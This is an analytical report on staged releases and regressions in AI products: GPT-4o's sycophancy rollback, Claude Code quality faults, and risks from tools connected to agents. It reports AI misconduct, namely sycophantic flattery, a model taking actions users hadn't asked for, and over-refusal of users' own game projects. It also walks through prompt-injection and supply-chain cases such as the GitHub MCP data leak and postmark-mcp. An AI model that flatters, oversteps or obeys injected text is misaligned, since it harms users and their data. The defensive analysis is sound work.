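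Changing the system prompt was the fast remedy because OpenAI could do it without replacing the model or waiting for new training. Willison (2025) compared the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

The patch only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm but gives no measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's replies less than changes in its training. The new prompt instructed the model not to be sycophantic but didn't undo the training that had made it so.

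A quick fix can also mislead people about the cause. An OpenAI employee first announced that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and that it had found a fix. OpenAI later confirmed that the original system message was not to blame, and other observers said its wording had been in use since long before the problem appeared. An instruction not to flatter people will reduce flattery whatever the cause, so the success of the patch was poor evidence that the original message had caused it.

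The rollback removed the faulty model but took about a day, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. AWS's target is five minutes, though ChatGPT is far larger than most services. Because the rollback took so long, it was useful to have a prompt patch as well.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the version that OpenAI restored as GG, an update from late March, and count it among the sycophantic versions. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted on Sunday that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

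Although GG was the previous version, it was therefore not really a known-good one, and going back to it made ChatGPT safer but not fully safe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. This evidence is not enough to attribute the cases to a single version, and HH was in use for only a few days, but the cases are a reason to choose the rollback target carefully.

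### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. Users would be able to opt in to an "alpha" phase to try some updates early, and the company would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

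OpenAI had added a sycophancy test by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies to real users, a kind of online measurement the April test lacked. Sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o in replies to free users and 75% lower in replies to paying users.

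However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. That could repeat the original mistake, because a model may learn to satisfy whatever produces the score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that such training may produce flattery that people don't notice. In October 2025, outside tests by Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The tests didn't measure sycophancy, but the result makes it less likely that OpenAI had only improved its own score.

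OpenAI has since extended its tests to related behaviour. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a safety comparison for a routine update, between ChatGPT's default model of 15 August and the update of 3 October. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with a check on every reply, which helps with problems that develop gradually. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before that release. This resembles the promised alpha phase, although chosen partners may use a model differently from ordinary volunteers.

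Replaying past conversations with a new model is another improvement, but it would not necessarily have caught the April fault. The 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked do not include sycophancy by name. The closest is emotional reliance, which they forecast at 10.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 32.1, three times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 12.6 as the forecast would have been slightly more accurate.

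OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour is harder to judge. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks the new model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that the rates were low. That may have been the right decision, but a company that measures a behaviour still has to decide how much of it to accept.

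The commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI can measure sycophancy much better than it could in April, but it still has a business reason to want some of the user engagement that sycophancy produces.

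### Would a longer or larger canary have caught it?

Testing the update on more people with the same measures would probably have made things worse, because the case for launching would have looked stronger. Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 60% of the replies they rated from the old model and 62% from the new one. With 1,000 ratings for each model, the difference could easily be chance, but with 100,000 it would almost certainly be real.

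A longer test might have helped if users had grown tired of the flattery. But GG had been ChatGPT's default for about four weeks before HH replaced it, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it for being sycophantic. OpenAI even went back to GG after withdrawing HH. GG may have been milder than HH, so the comparison is imperfect, but a month of use by everyone is much longer than most canary tests last.

The early complaints are the best argument for a larger canary. ChatGPT's most vocal users objected to HH almost immediately after its release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a 5% stage would have included roughly 25 million of them. Some would probably have posted their absurd conversations online, and OpenAI could have stopped the rollout before it reached the other 95%. Instead, OpenAI completed the rollout in about a day and learned most of what it needed to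 know over the weekend.

Even so, the larger canary would have worked only if somebody had read the complaints and given them more weight than the ratings. A small test with a better measure could have detected the problem sooner. If 5% of the old model's replies were sycophantic and 10% of the new model's were, the sample-size formula used for support agents gives about 430 replies from each model. Even with extra replies to allow for labelling mistakes, that is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's traffic.

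OpenAI would have had to think of measuring sycophancy, but its own Model Spec and the experts' concerns gave it reason to. For faults that nobody has thought of, Williams and colleagues also use an automated audit that searches replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They found that the audit would have caught, before release, GPT-5.1's use of a browser as a calculator. This is encouraging, but one success with a fairly common fault does not yet justify ignoring testers who think a model feels off.

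## Three overlapping changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

OpenAI had one faulty update to withdraw in April 2025. A year later Anthropic had three faulty changes to find, and at first it could not tell that there were three. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. In March and April 2026 users complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to these changes:

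| Change | In effect in 2026 | Days | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Old reasoning discarded after a break | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

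All three were changes to the software around the model. Developers who called the models directly, through Anthropic's programming interface, were unaffected.

### A setting, a bug and a prompt

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made it the default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, wrote that a dialog told users about the change and let them opt out. The opt-out did not make the change a canary release, because people who opt out of a setting differ from those who don't and are therefore a poor control group.

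Users soon complained. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and after 34 days the company restored the old default. Anthropic had seen some loss of intelligence in its tests before the release but had misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change contained a programming bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. Once a session has been idle for an hour, the cached copy is gone and the system must process the conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned. The bug made the program drop it again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record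 of its reasons as it worked.

The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A team might therefore have caught this bug by comparing cache misses in resumed sessions with those in a control group, without judging the quality of any code.

The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic wrote it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The company had already noted that this wordiness made the model better at hard problems, so some loss of performance was foreseeable.

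Anthropic meant all three changes to save time or computing, though some commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suspected that cost was the real motive for the second. The lower effort and the length limit would probably have looked good in a canary release judged on speed and cost, as web services often are.

### Why the cause was hard to find

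Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days, and none of the three was in effect for six days in mid-April. Still, the product was worse for users in different ways, on and off, for almost seven weeks. The first fault would not have affected users who had chosen high effort, and the second would not have affected those who never took a long break. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but the reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

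The effect of the length limit was also hard to isolate because Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4.7. Anyone comparing 15 April with 17 April was comparing two models as well as two prompts. Google's rule of running one canary at a time is meant to prevent this overlap.

The caching bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and a period of use by staff. Two unrelated changes helped to hide it. One was an internal experiment with how messages queue on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

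Many employees were also using a version of Claude Code for testing new features, rather than the one customers had. Anthropic has promised that more of them will use the public version. This is sensible, but wider use might not have caught the caching bug, because the display change hid it even when Anthropic tested external versions.

A fault that affects only some sessions is also harder to detect in an overall average. Suppose that 5% of sessions resume after a long break and that the bug cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 79%, and detecting that drop takes about 25,600 sessions per group by the sample-size formula used for support agents. If the engineers look only at resumed sessions, they need about 80 per group, which they could collect from roughly 1,600 sessions of all kinds per group. Anthropic had designed the change for resumed sessions,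 so it already knew which ones to look at. The canary would also have had to run for more than an hour, because the bug could not occur sooner.

A team that doesn't have time to run canaries one at a time could use a factorial experiment, in which it switches each change on or off at random for each user, independently of the others. Two changes produce four groups. Suppose 80% of tasks succeed with neither change, 78% with only the first, 79% with only the second and 70% with both. If the two losses added up, the last figure would be 77%, so combining the changes lowers the success rate by another 7 points, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

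But testing three changes this way requires eight groups, and measuring how two changes interact takes four times as much data as measuring the effect of one with the same precision. One group also has to receive all three changes at once. Neither of Anthropic's postmortems describes an experiment like this.

Outsiders tried to find the cause from their own records. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching before it edited towards editing immediately. Records like these can't show which change was responsible. But the order in which an agent reads and edits files would be a useful measure for a canary release, because a program can check it with little computation.

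Anthropic says users' reports ultimately allowed it to find the faults. Such reports are less reliable when nobody is watching the agent. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing without any decline in Anthropic's chosen evaluations. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to see what each contributed, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the limit.

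Anthropic doesn't say how large this evaluation was or whether 3% means percentage points. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, the usual formula gives about 2,940 tasks per prompt to detect it reliably. If both prompts run on the same tasks and get different results on a tenth of them, about 870 tasks are enough. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases that a team can run on every change, but by the same calculation a set of 200 can reliably detect only a fall of about 6 points. Several weeks of tests could therefore show no regression despite a 3-point loss.

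Ablation can also produce false alarms. Removing 40 lines one at a time and running five evaluations after each removal makes 200 comparisons, about ten of which would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The drop is less likely to be chance because both models showed it, although this is weaker evidence than two independent results if the models did the same tasks.

Another weakness of the method is that lines of a prompt affect one another. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. If a prompt has two instructions to keep answers short, removing either one may make no difference, even though the pair is harmful. Testing every pair in a 40-line prompt would take 780 ablations.

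This may explain a Reddit user's complaint, reported by InfoQ, that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had withdrawn the limit. Those instructions could have been older lines with a similar effect. The user built a workaround and found that it improved Claude's work. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's experience without a control group is weak support.

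*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* provides more controlled evidence about prompt edits. It tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about matters such as format. The baseline for each task was a plain prompt, and there were four variants. The first added generic rules to the user's prompt, the second used a full "improved" system prompt, and the third added guidance designed not to conflict with the task. The fourth added only a short wrapper and changed very little.

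| Cases passed out of 30 | Baseline | Generic rules | Full improved prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, answers with citations | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, answers with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

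The generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and cut its citation score from 26 to 9. A team that tested only extraction would have considered them a clear improvement. Llama's citation score rose by three cases with the same rules, which is a reason to test a prompt on every model that will use it, although so small a gain could easily be chance.

These experiments are small. Each model tried each case once, 40 of the 90 cases came from templates, and one person wrote both the prompts and the tests. The citation test checked for citation markers and expected words, not whether the sources supported the answers. In an earlier comparison with 20 cases, the improved prompt lowered Llama's extraction score from 100% to 90%, the opposite of the later result. The experiments are good evidence that a sensible-looking edit can do serious damage, but they can't be used to predict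 the effect of any particular edit to Claude Code.

### Faults that got past the canary groups in 2025

Anthropic had conducted a similar investigation seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Sonnet 4, initially 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, that accidentally sent more requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Rolling back the load-balancing change would have reduced the problem but not removed it, because the original fault predated that change by more than three weeks, so Anthropic had to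 correct the routing itself.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because an agent makes so many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone making 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server. In practice, later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the requests weren't independent and some users were affected much more than others.

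The second fault, on 25 August, came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third fault affected how Claude chooses its next word. The system saved time by using an approximate method to find the most probable words, but a bug in the software that prepares programs for the chips sometimes made the results completely wrong. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. In late August 2025 the engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and after that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

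Anthropic rolled back this change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled it back for Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there. That seems wise, since a rollback can take much less work than proving that a change is at fault.

Anthropic's engineers normally run benchmarks and safety evaluations, make spot checks and deploy to small canary groups first. The company doesn't say how large these groups were or how long the canaries lasted. It mostly blames its measurements. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone badly. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect online complaints to particular changes, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect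 the load balancing.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems serving users. This work may have helped the company immediately confirm in 2026 that the servers running the models were not at fault. But the new faults were in the software around the model, and Anthropic again had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from ordinary variation.

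### The remedies and what happened next

After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to continue the ablations and to make sure that instructions written for one model reach only that model. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, it would add more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period.

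A soak period is a fixed time that a release must spend at one stage before it goes to more users, even if early results look good. It gives slow faults time to appear, so it would have suited the caching bug, whose effects appeared only after a long break and several more turns. It would have been less useful for the length limit, because the evaluations used in weeks of internal testing had already missed the loss. The lower effort setting needed a quicker decision, because complaints began soon after the release. A randomised comparison of the two defaults that included user satisfaction as a measure might have settled the choice in less than 34 days.

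Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. When it gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and the code they depended on, the model found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew there was a bug to find and doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

Little public evidence shows whether the remedies work. In July, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced the removal of over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Limiting the cut to those models is consistent with the April promise. According to i-SCOOP, Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It had also found no loss from the length limit, so the value of this result depends on how much broader the evaluations have become. A shorter prompt is at least easier to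 test, since cutting 40 lines to 8 reduces the number of pairs of lines from 780 to 28.

Medium effort became a default again with Opus 5.5 in September. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. That is a better reason for the change than Anthropic had in March, when its tests showed a slight loss, though the result is still Anthropic's own. An application that never sets the effort level will move from high to medium when it switches to Opus 5.5.

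The best example of staged release at Anthropic comes from a different product, the claude.ai website and desktop app. During two weeks in August, Anthropic's engineers merged more than 3,000 changes to speed it up, with Claude writing the fixes. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes how they put risky changes behind feature flags, which turn a change on or off, and gave the riskiest to employees first. Anthropic says none of the changes caused an incident for customers or a rollback.

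This is impressive, but speed is much easier to test than intelligence. The engineers could count the processor instructions a piece of code used, get the same result each time, and automatically reject any change that raised the count. No similar count exists for how well an agent understands a programming problem. The volume of changes to Claude Code is also a reason for care. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) notes that Claude, working through the chat program Slack, now lands 65% of the team's product code changes.

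In late October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to stop it recreating other people's video games. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that users then complained that Claude Code refused to work on their own games and to reverse-engineer software, which the two sentences were not meant to cover. Jarred Walton, a former writer for the site, found that Opus 5.5 had stopped helping him check software he was developing, while Opus 4.8 still would. Because both the model and the prompt differed, his comparison can't establish which was responsible. A better test would be to run Opus 5.5 on the same task with and without the two sentences.

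## Outside tools connected to a working agent

Anthropic wrote the setting, the code and the prompt that made Claude Code worse, so it could look for the cause in its own records. An operator that connects an outside tool to an agent has fewer records to search, because the tool's owner wrote its description and code and can change both without asking the operator.

A risk assessment can become outdated as soon as an outside tool is connected, because the agent can combine the new tool with those it already had. The assessment can also become outdated later if the owner changes the tool. Security researchers documented both problems in 2025.

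### Safe tools that are dangerous together

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a bug in a public repository by opening an "issue". GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and code and propose changes on the user's behalf.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, the security company that found the problem, describes how a stranger could use the GitHub MCP server to get at private data. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories, then posted an issue containing a prompt injection on the public one. When the user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent followed the injected instructions. It collected information from the private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America,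 and put it in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

This demonstration used repositories made for the purpose, so it isn't evidence that criminals ever did the same. But the problem is hard to fix because none of the tools was malicious or broken. The agent used the user's own account and did only what that account allowed. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take.

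By default, Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call. An attentive user might have wondered why a question about a public game required opening a private repository. But Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why such attacks work. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read. If an agent has the trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally, an attacker who can get it to read their text may be able to make it send the data out. Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data was sent out, but they can't do this for tools that users combine themselves.

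GitHub's server supplied all three abilities by itself. The danger is easier to miss when they come from separate tools. Suppose the online shop also has an agent that helps its staff, and that the team considers three tools for it. One looks up customers' details, another reads product reviews, which anyone can write, and the last sends emails. Here is what someone could achieve by posting a review with instructions for the agent in it:

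| Tools connected | What the hostile review could achieve |
|---|---|
| Customer lookup and email sender | Nothing, because the agent never reads reviews |
| Customer lookup and review reader | A misleading answer to a member of staff |
| Review reader and email sender | An unwanted email without customers' details |
| All three | An email of customers' details to a stranger |

Assessing the tools one at a time, or even in pairs, would miss the danger in the last row. That danger arises when the team connects the final tool, whichever one that is. If it is the review reader, the team may well approve it without much thought, because it only reads text that is already public.

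### Counting the combinations

A set of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 triples. An eleventh tool adds 10 pairs, one with each existing tool, and 45 triples, one with each existing pair, bringing the totals to 55 pairs and 165 triples.

Most of these combinations will be harmless, but adding one tool can sharply increase the number of dangerous ones. Suppose five of the ten tools read private data, the other five read text from strangers, and none can send anything out. None of the 120 triples completes the trifecta. If the eleventh tool sends emails, 25 of the 45 new triples (5 × 5) complete it.

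Tools also tend to arrive in groups, because connecting a server connects every tool on it. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found that most had four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91. Connecting all 91 to an agent with ten tools would add 5,005 pairs and 166,530 triples of tools.

Testing all 166,530 combinations is impractical, but the team can ask three questions about each tool, namely whether it reads private data, whether it reads text that strangers can write, and whether it can send anything out. For eleven tools, that makes 33 questions. If the agent as a whole has all three abilities, the team can look more closely at the tools that provide them.

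### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. This is safe, but it rules out some assistants that people want. For example, an assistant that reads and answers its owner's email has all three abilities.

It is also hard to decide which tools can send data out. Willison points out that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough. On a strict reading, the customer lookup and review reader in the shop example are safe together only if the staff's screen doesn't load images from addresses that the agent writes. A team that applies the rule this strictly will find that many ordinary tools count as able to send data out, and may start to ignore the rule.

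Another objection is that the trifecta covers only data theft. A dishonest customer can talk the shop's support agent into a refund without needing any private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and deals with some of this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
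- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes payments, deletions and bookings, which the trifecta leaves out. An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the operator should have another reliable way to check them.

Meta gives an email assistant as an example. The operator can keep out untrusted input by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, prevent access to sensitive data by running it in a test environment without such data, or limit its ability to send messages by having a person check each draft. An agent's access can also change during a session. For instance, it might search the web first and gain access to internal systems only after losing its ability to communicate.

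Removing a property works better than recognising attacks. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, a filter with a 95% chance of stopping each one has a 64% chance of letting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Invariant Labs, which sells security products for agents, proposes a fixed rule that lets an agent open only one repository per session. The rule would have stopped the leak in the demonstration however the attacker had worded the issue, but it would also block legitimate work across two repositories.

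Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that human approval fits badly with agents that work in the background. Meta also acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and the "Always Allow" habit shows that this is a real problem.

The result can also depend on how a team labels its systems. The shop's support agent reads messages from strangers (A) and can pay refunds (C). If the team counts the refund function as a sensitive system (B), the agent has all three properties and needs a person's approval. If the team doesn't, the same agent needs no approval. Having two properties instead of three lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Even an agent that clearly has only A and C could be manipulated into deleting files or posting abuse.

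I would add the limit to one session to the list of weaknesses, except that the difficulty lies with agents that remember things.

An agent might copy a hostile sentence into its notes on Monday, when it can't access private data, and read it back on Tuesday, when it can. The attack then has all three properties even though each session has only two. An operator therefore has to treat notes as untrusted if they come from a session that included untrusted text.

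### Tools that change after approval

Postmark is a service that sends emails for other companies' software. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to Postmark published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry from which programmers install code. The package let an agent send emails through Postmark. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the problem, 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

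OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the harmful change to version 1.0.16. According to the technology news site The Stack, Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm.

It is less clear how much trust the package had earned. Koi describes it as part of developers' daily work and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 harmless versions were released within about two days.

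The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. However, one team may download a package many times, and Koi sells protection against such packages.

An ordinary canary release would probably have passed version 1.0.16, because the emails arrived, the tool reported success, and customers had no reason to complain. A canary with 5% of the traffic would have limited the leak to about 5% of the emails, but even one of those could have exposed a password. The fault occurred in every email, so an engineer could have found it by sending a single test message and comparing the recipients the agent had requested with those in the mail log.

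The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but that did not remove the copies people had already installed. Users had to uninstall it themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had a fault in its approval step for MCP servers. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that names MCP servers and gives the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve a server the first time it appeared, but it tied the approval to the server's name.

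*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that someone with permission to edit a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the server's name. Cursor would run the new command on the colleague's computer without asking, and again every time the colleague opened the project.

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes Cursor's advisory, which confirms that an attacker could run code by modifying a configuration file the user already trusted. The security company Tenable reports that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now requires a new approval.

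### Pinning, hashing and renewed approval

Version pinning means specifying one exact version of a tool to install, such as 1.0.15, rather than the latest. The tool then stays the same until somebody changes the version number. A team that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the hidden copies.

However, by ThaiCERT's dates, only people who installed the package in roughly its first two days could have been in that position. Anyone who installed it later and pinned the newest version would have pinned the harmful one. Pinning is only as good as the team's assessment of the pinned version. The simplest and most useful check in this case was to ask Postmark whether the package was theirs. Pinning also delays security fixes, so the team still has to review new versions regularly.

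A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text or file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. When a person approves a tool, the agent's software can store a hash of the tool's name, description and input specification, then recalculate it at each connection. If the description of the shop's refund tool changed from "use this only when the carrier confirms a loss" to "use this to resolve complaints", the hashes would no longer match.

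Some such edits in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* raised a tool's use as much as tenfold. The operator can't count on being told about changes, because only 226 of the 1,470 servers in Microsoft's survey declared that their list of tools might change.

Renewed approval means blocking a changed tool until a person has approved it again, as Cursor now does. Frequent requests weaken this check. If an agent has 20 tools and each owner edits the wording once a month, the approver will get about one request every working day. Most will be for harmless rewording, and people will soon approve them without reading them. Showing the old and new text side by side would help, as would reserving the most prominent warnings for new commands, new inputs and wider permissions.

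The team must also decide what to hash. A hash of the tool's description would have missed the harmful version of postmark-mcp, because the change was in the code. Similarly, a hash of a configuration file won't reveal a change in a separate script that the configuration runs.

All these methods work less well for remote services. Some MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the team can inspect and pin the code. Others run on their owner's machines, and the agent receives only the tool's description and its responses. The owner can replace the program without changing the description.

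| What changes | Does pinning stop it? | Does hashing the description reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a new version of an installed package | Yes, if the pinned version is clean | No, if the description stays the same |
| The command behind an approved name | Not by itself | No, unless the hash also covers the command |
| The description on a remote server | No | Yes |
| The code on a remote server, behind the same description | No | No |

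For the last row, the operator can send the service the same test requests every day and compare the answers. This would catch a search tool that began to return different results, but not an email service that began to keep copies, because its answers would stay the same. The operator could put a made-up address in a test email and see whether anyone writes to it, but a thief might never use the address. The most reliable protection is to limit what the agent can send to the service.

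### How a new tool affects old tasks

A new tool can cause problems even if nobody attacks it and the agent never calls it. The model reads the descriptions of all available tools before it acts, so adding a description changes its input for every task. Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where reasonable tools make an agent less effective when present together.

Tools with the same name can cause confusion. Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including tools called "search" on 32 different servers. Some programs refuse to load two tools with the same name, while Claude Code adds a prefix to tell them apart. A tool's answer can also be too long for the model. One tool returned an average of 557,766 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, when GPT-5 could take in only 400,000.

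Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested whether added tools would draw an agent away from suitable ones. For each request, a search program picked the ten best matches from a pool of 300 tools, and a language model chose one of them. They then added five tools that looked relevant but did not do the job, some with labels such as "official" or "v2" in their names or descriptions.

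The paper reports an upper bound on the agent's success rate, the highest rate still consistent with 1,000 trials at 95% confidence. This bound fell from 81% with no added tools to 50% after one round of additions. The paper's headline figure is 20%, after ten rounds in which a program wrote new tools based on the agent's previous choice. But to succeed in that test, the agent had to choose correctly ten times in a row. An agent that was right 81% of the time, independently each time, would do that only 12% of the time. The rounds weren't really independent, because each trial repeated the same request, but the 20% still isn't comparable with the 81%, so the fall to 50% is the fairer measure.

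The search program was only part of the problem. When Yeon and colleagues made sure the ten tools always included a suitable one, the upper bound for ten correct choices in a row rose only to 43%. None of the five defences they tried raised that bound above 30% for these misleading tools.

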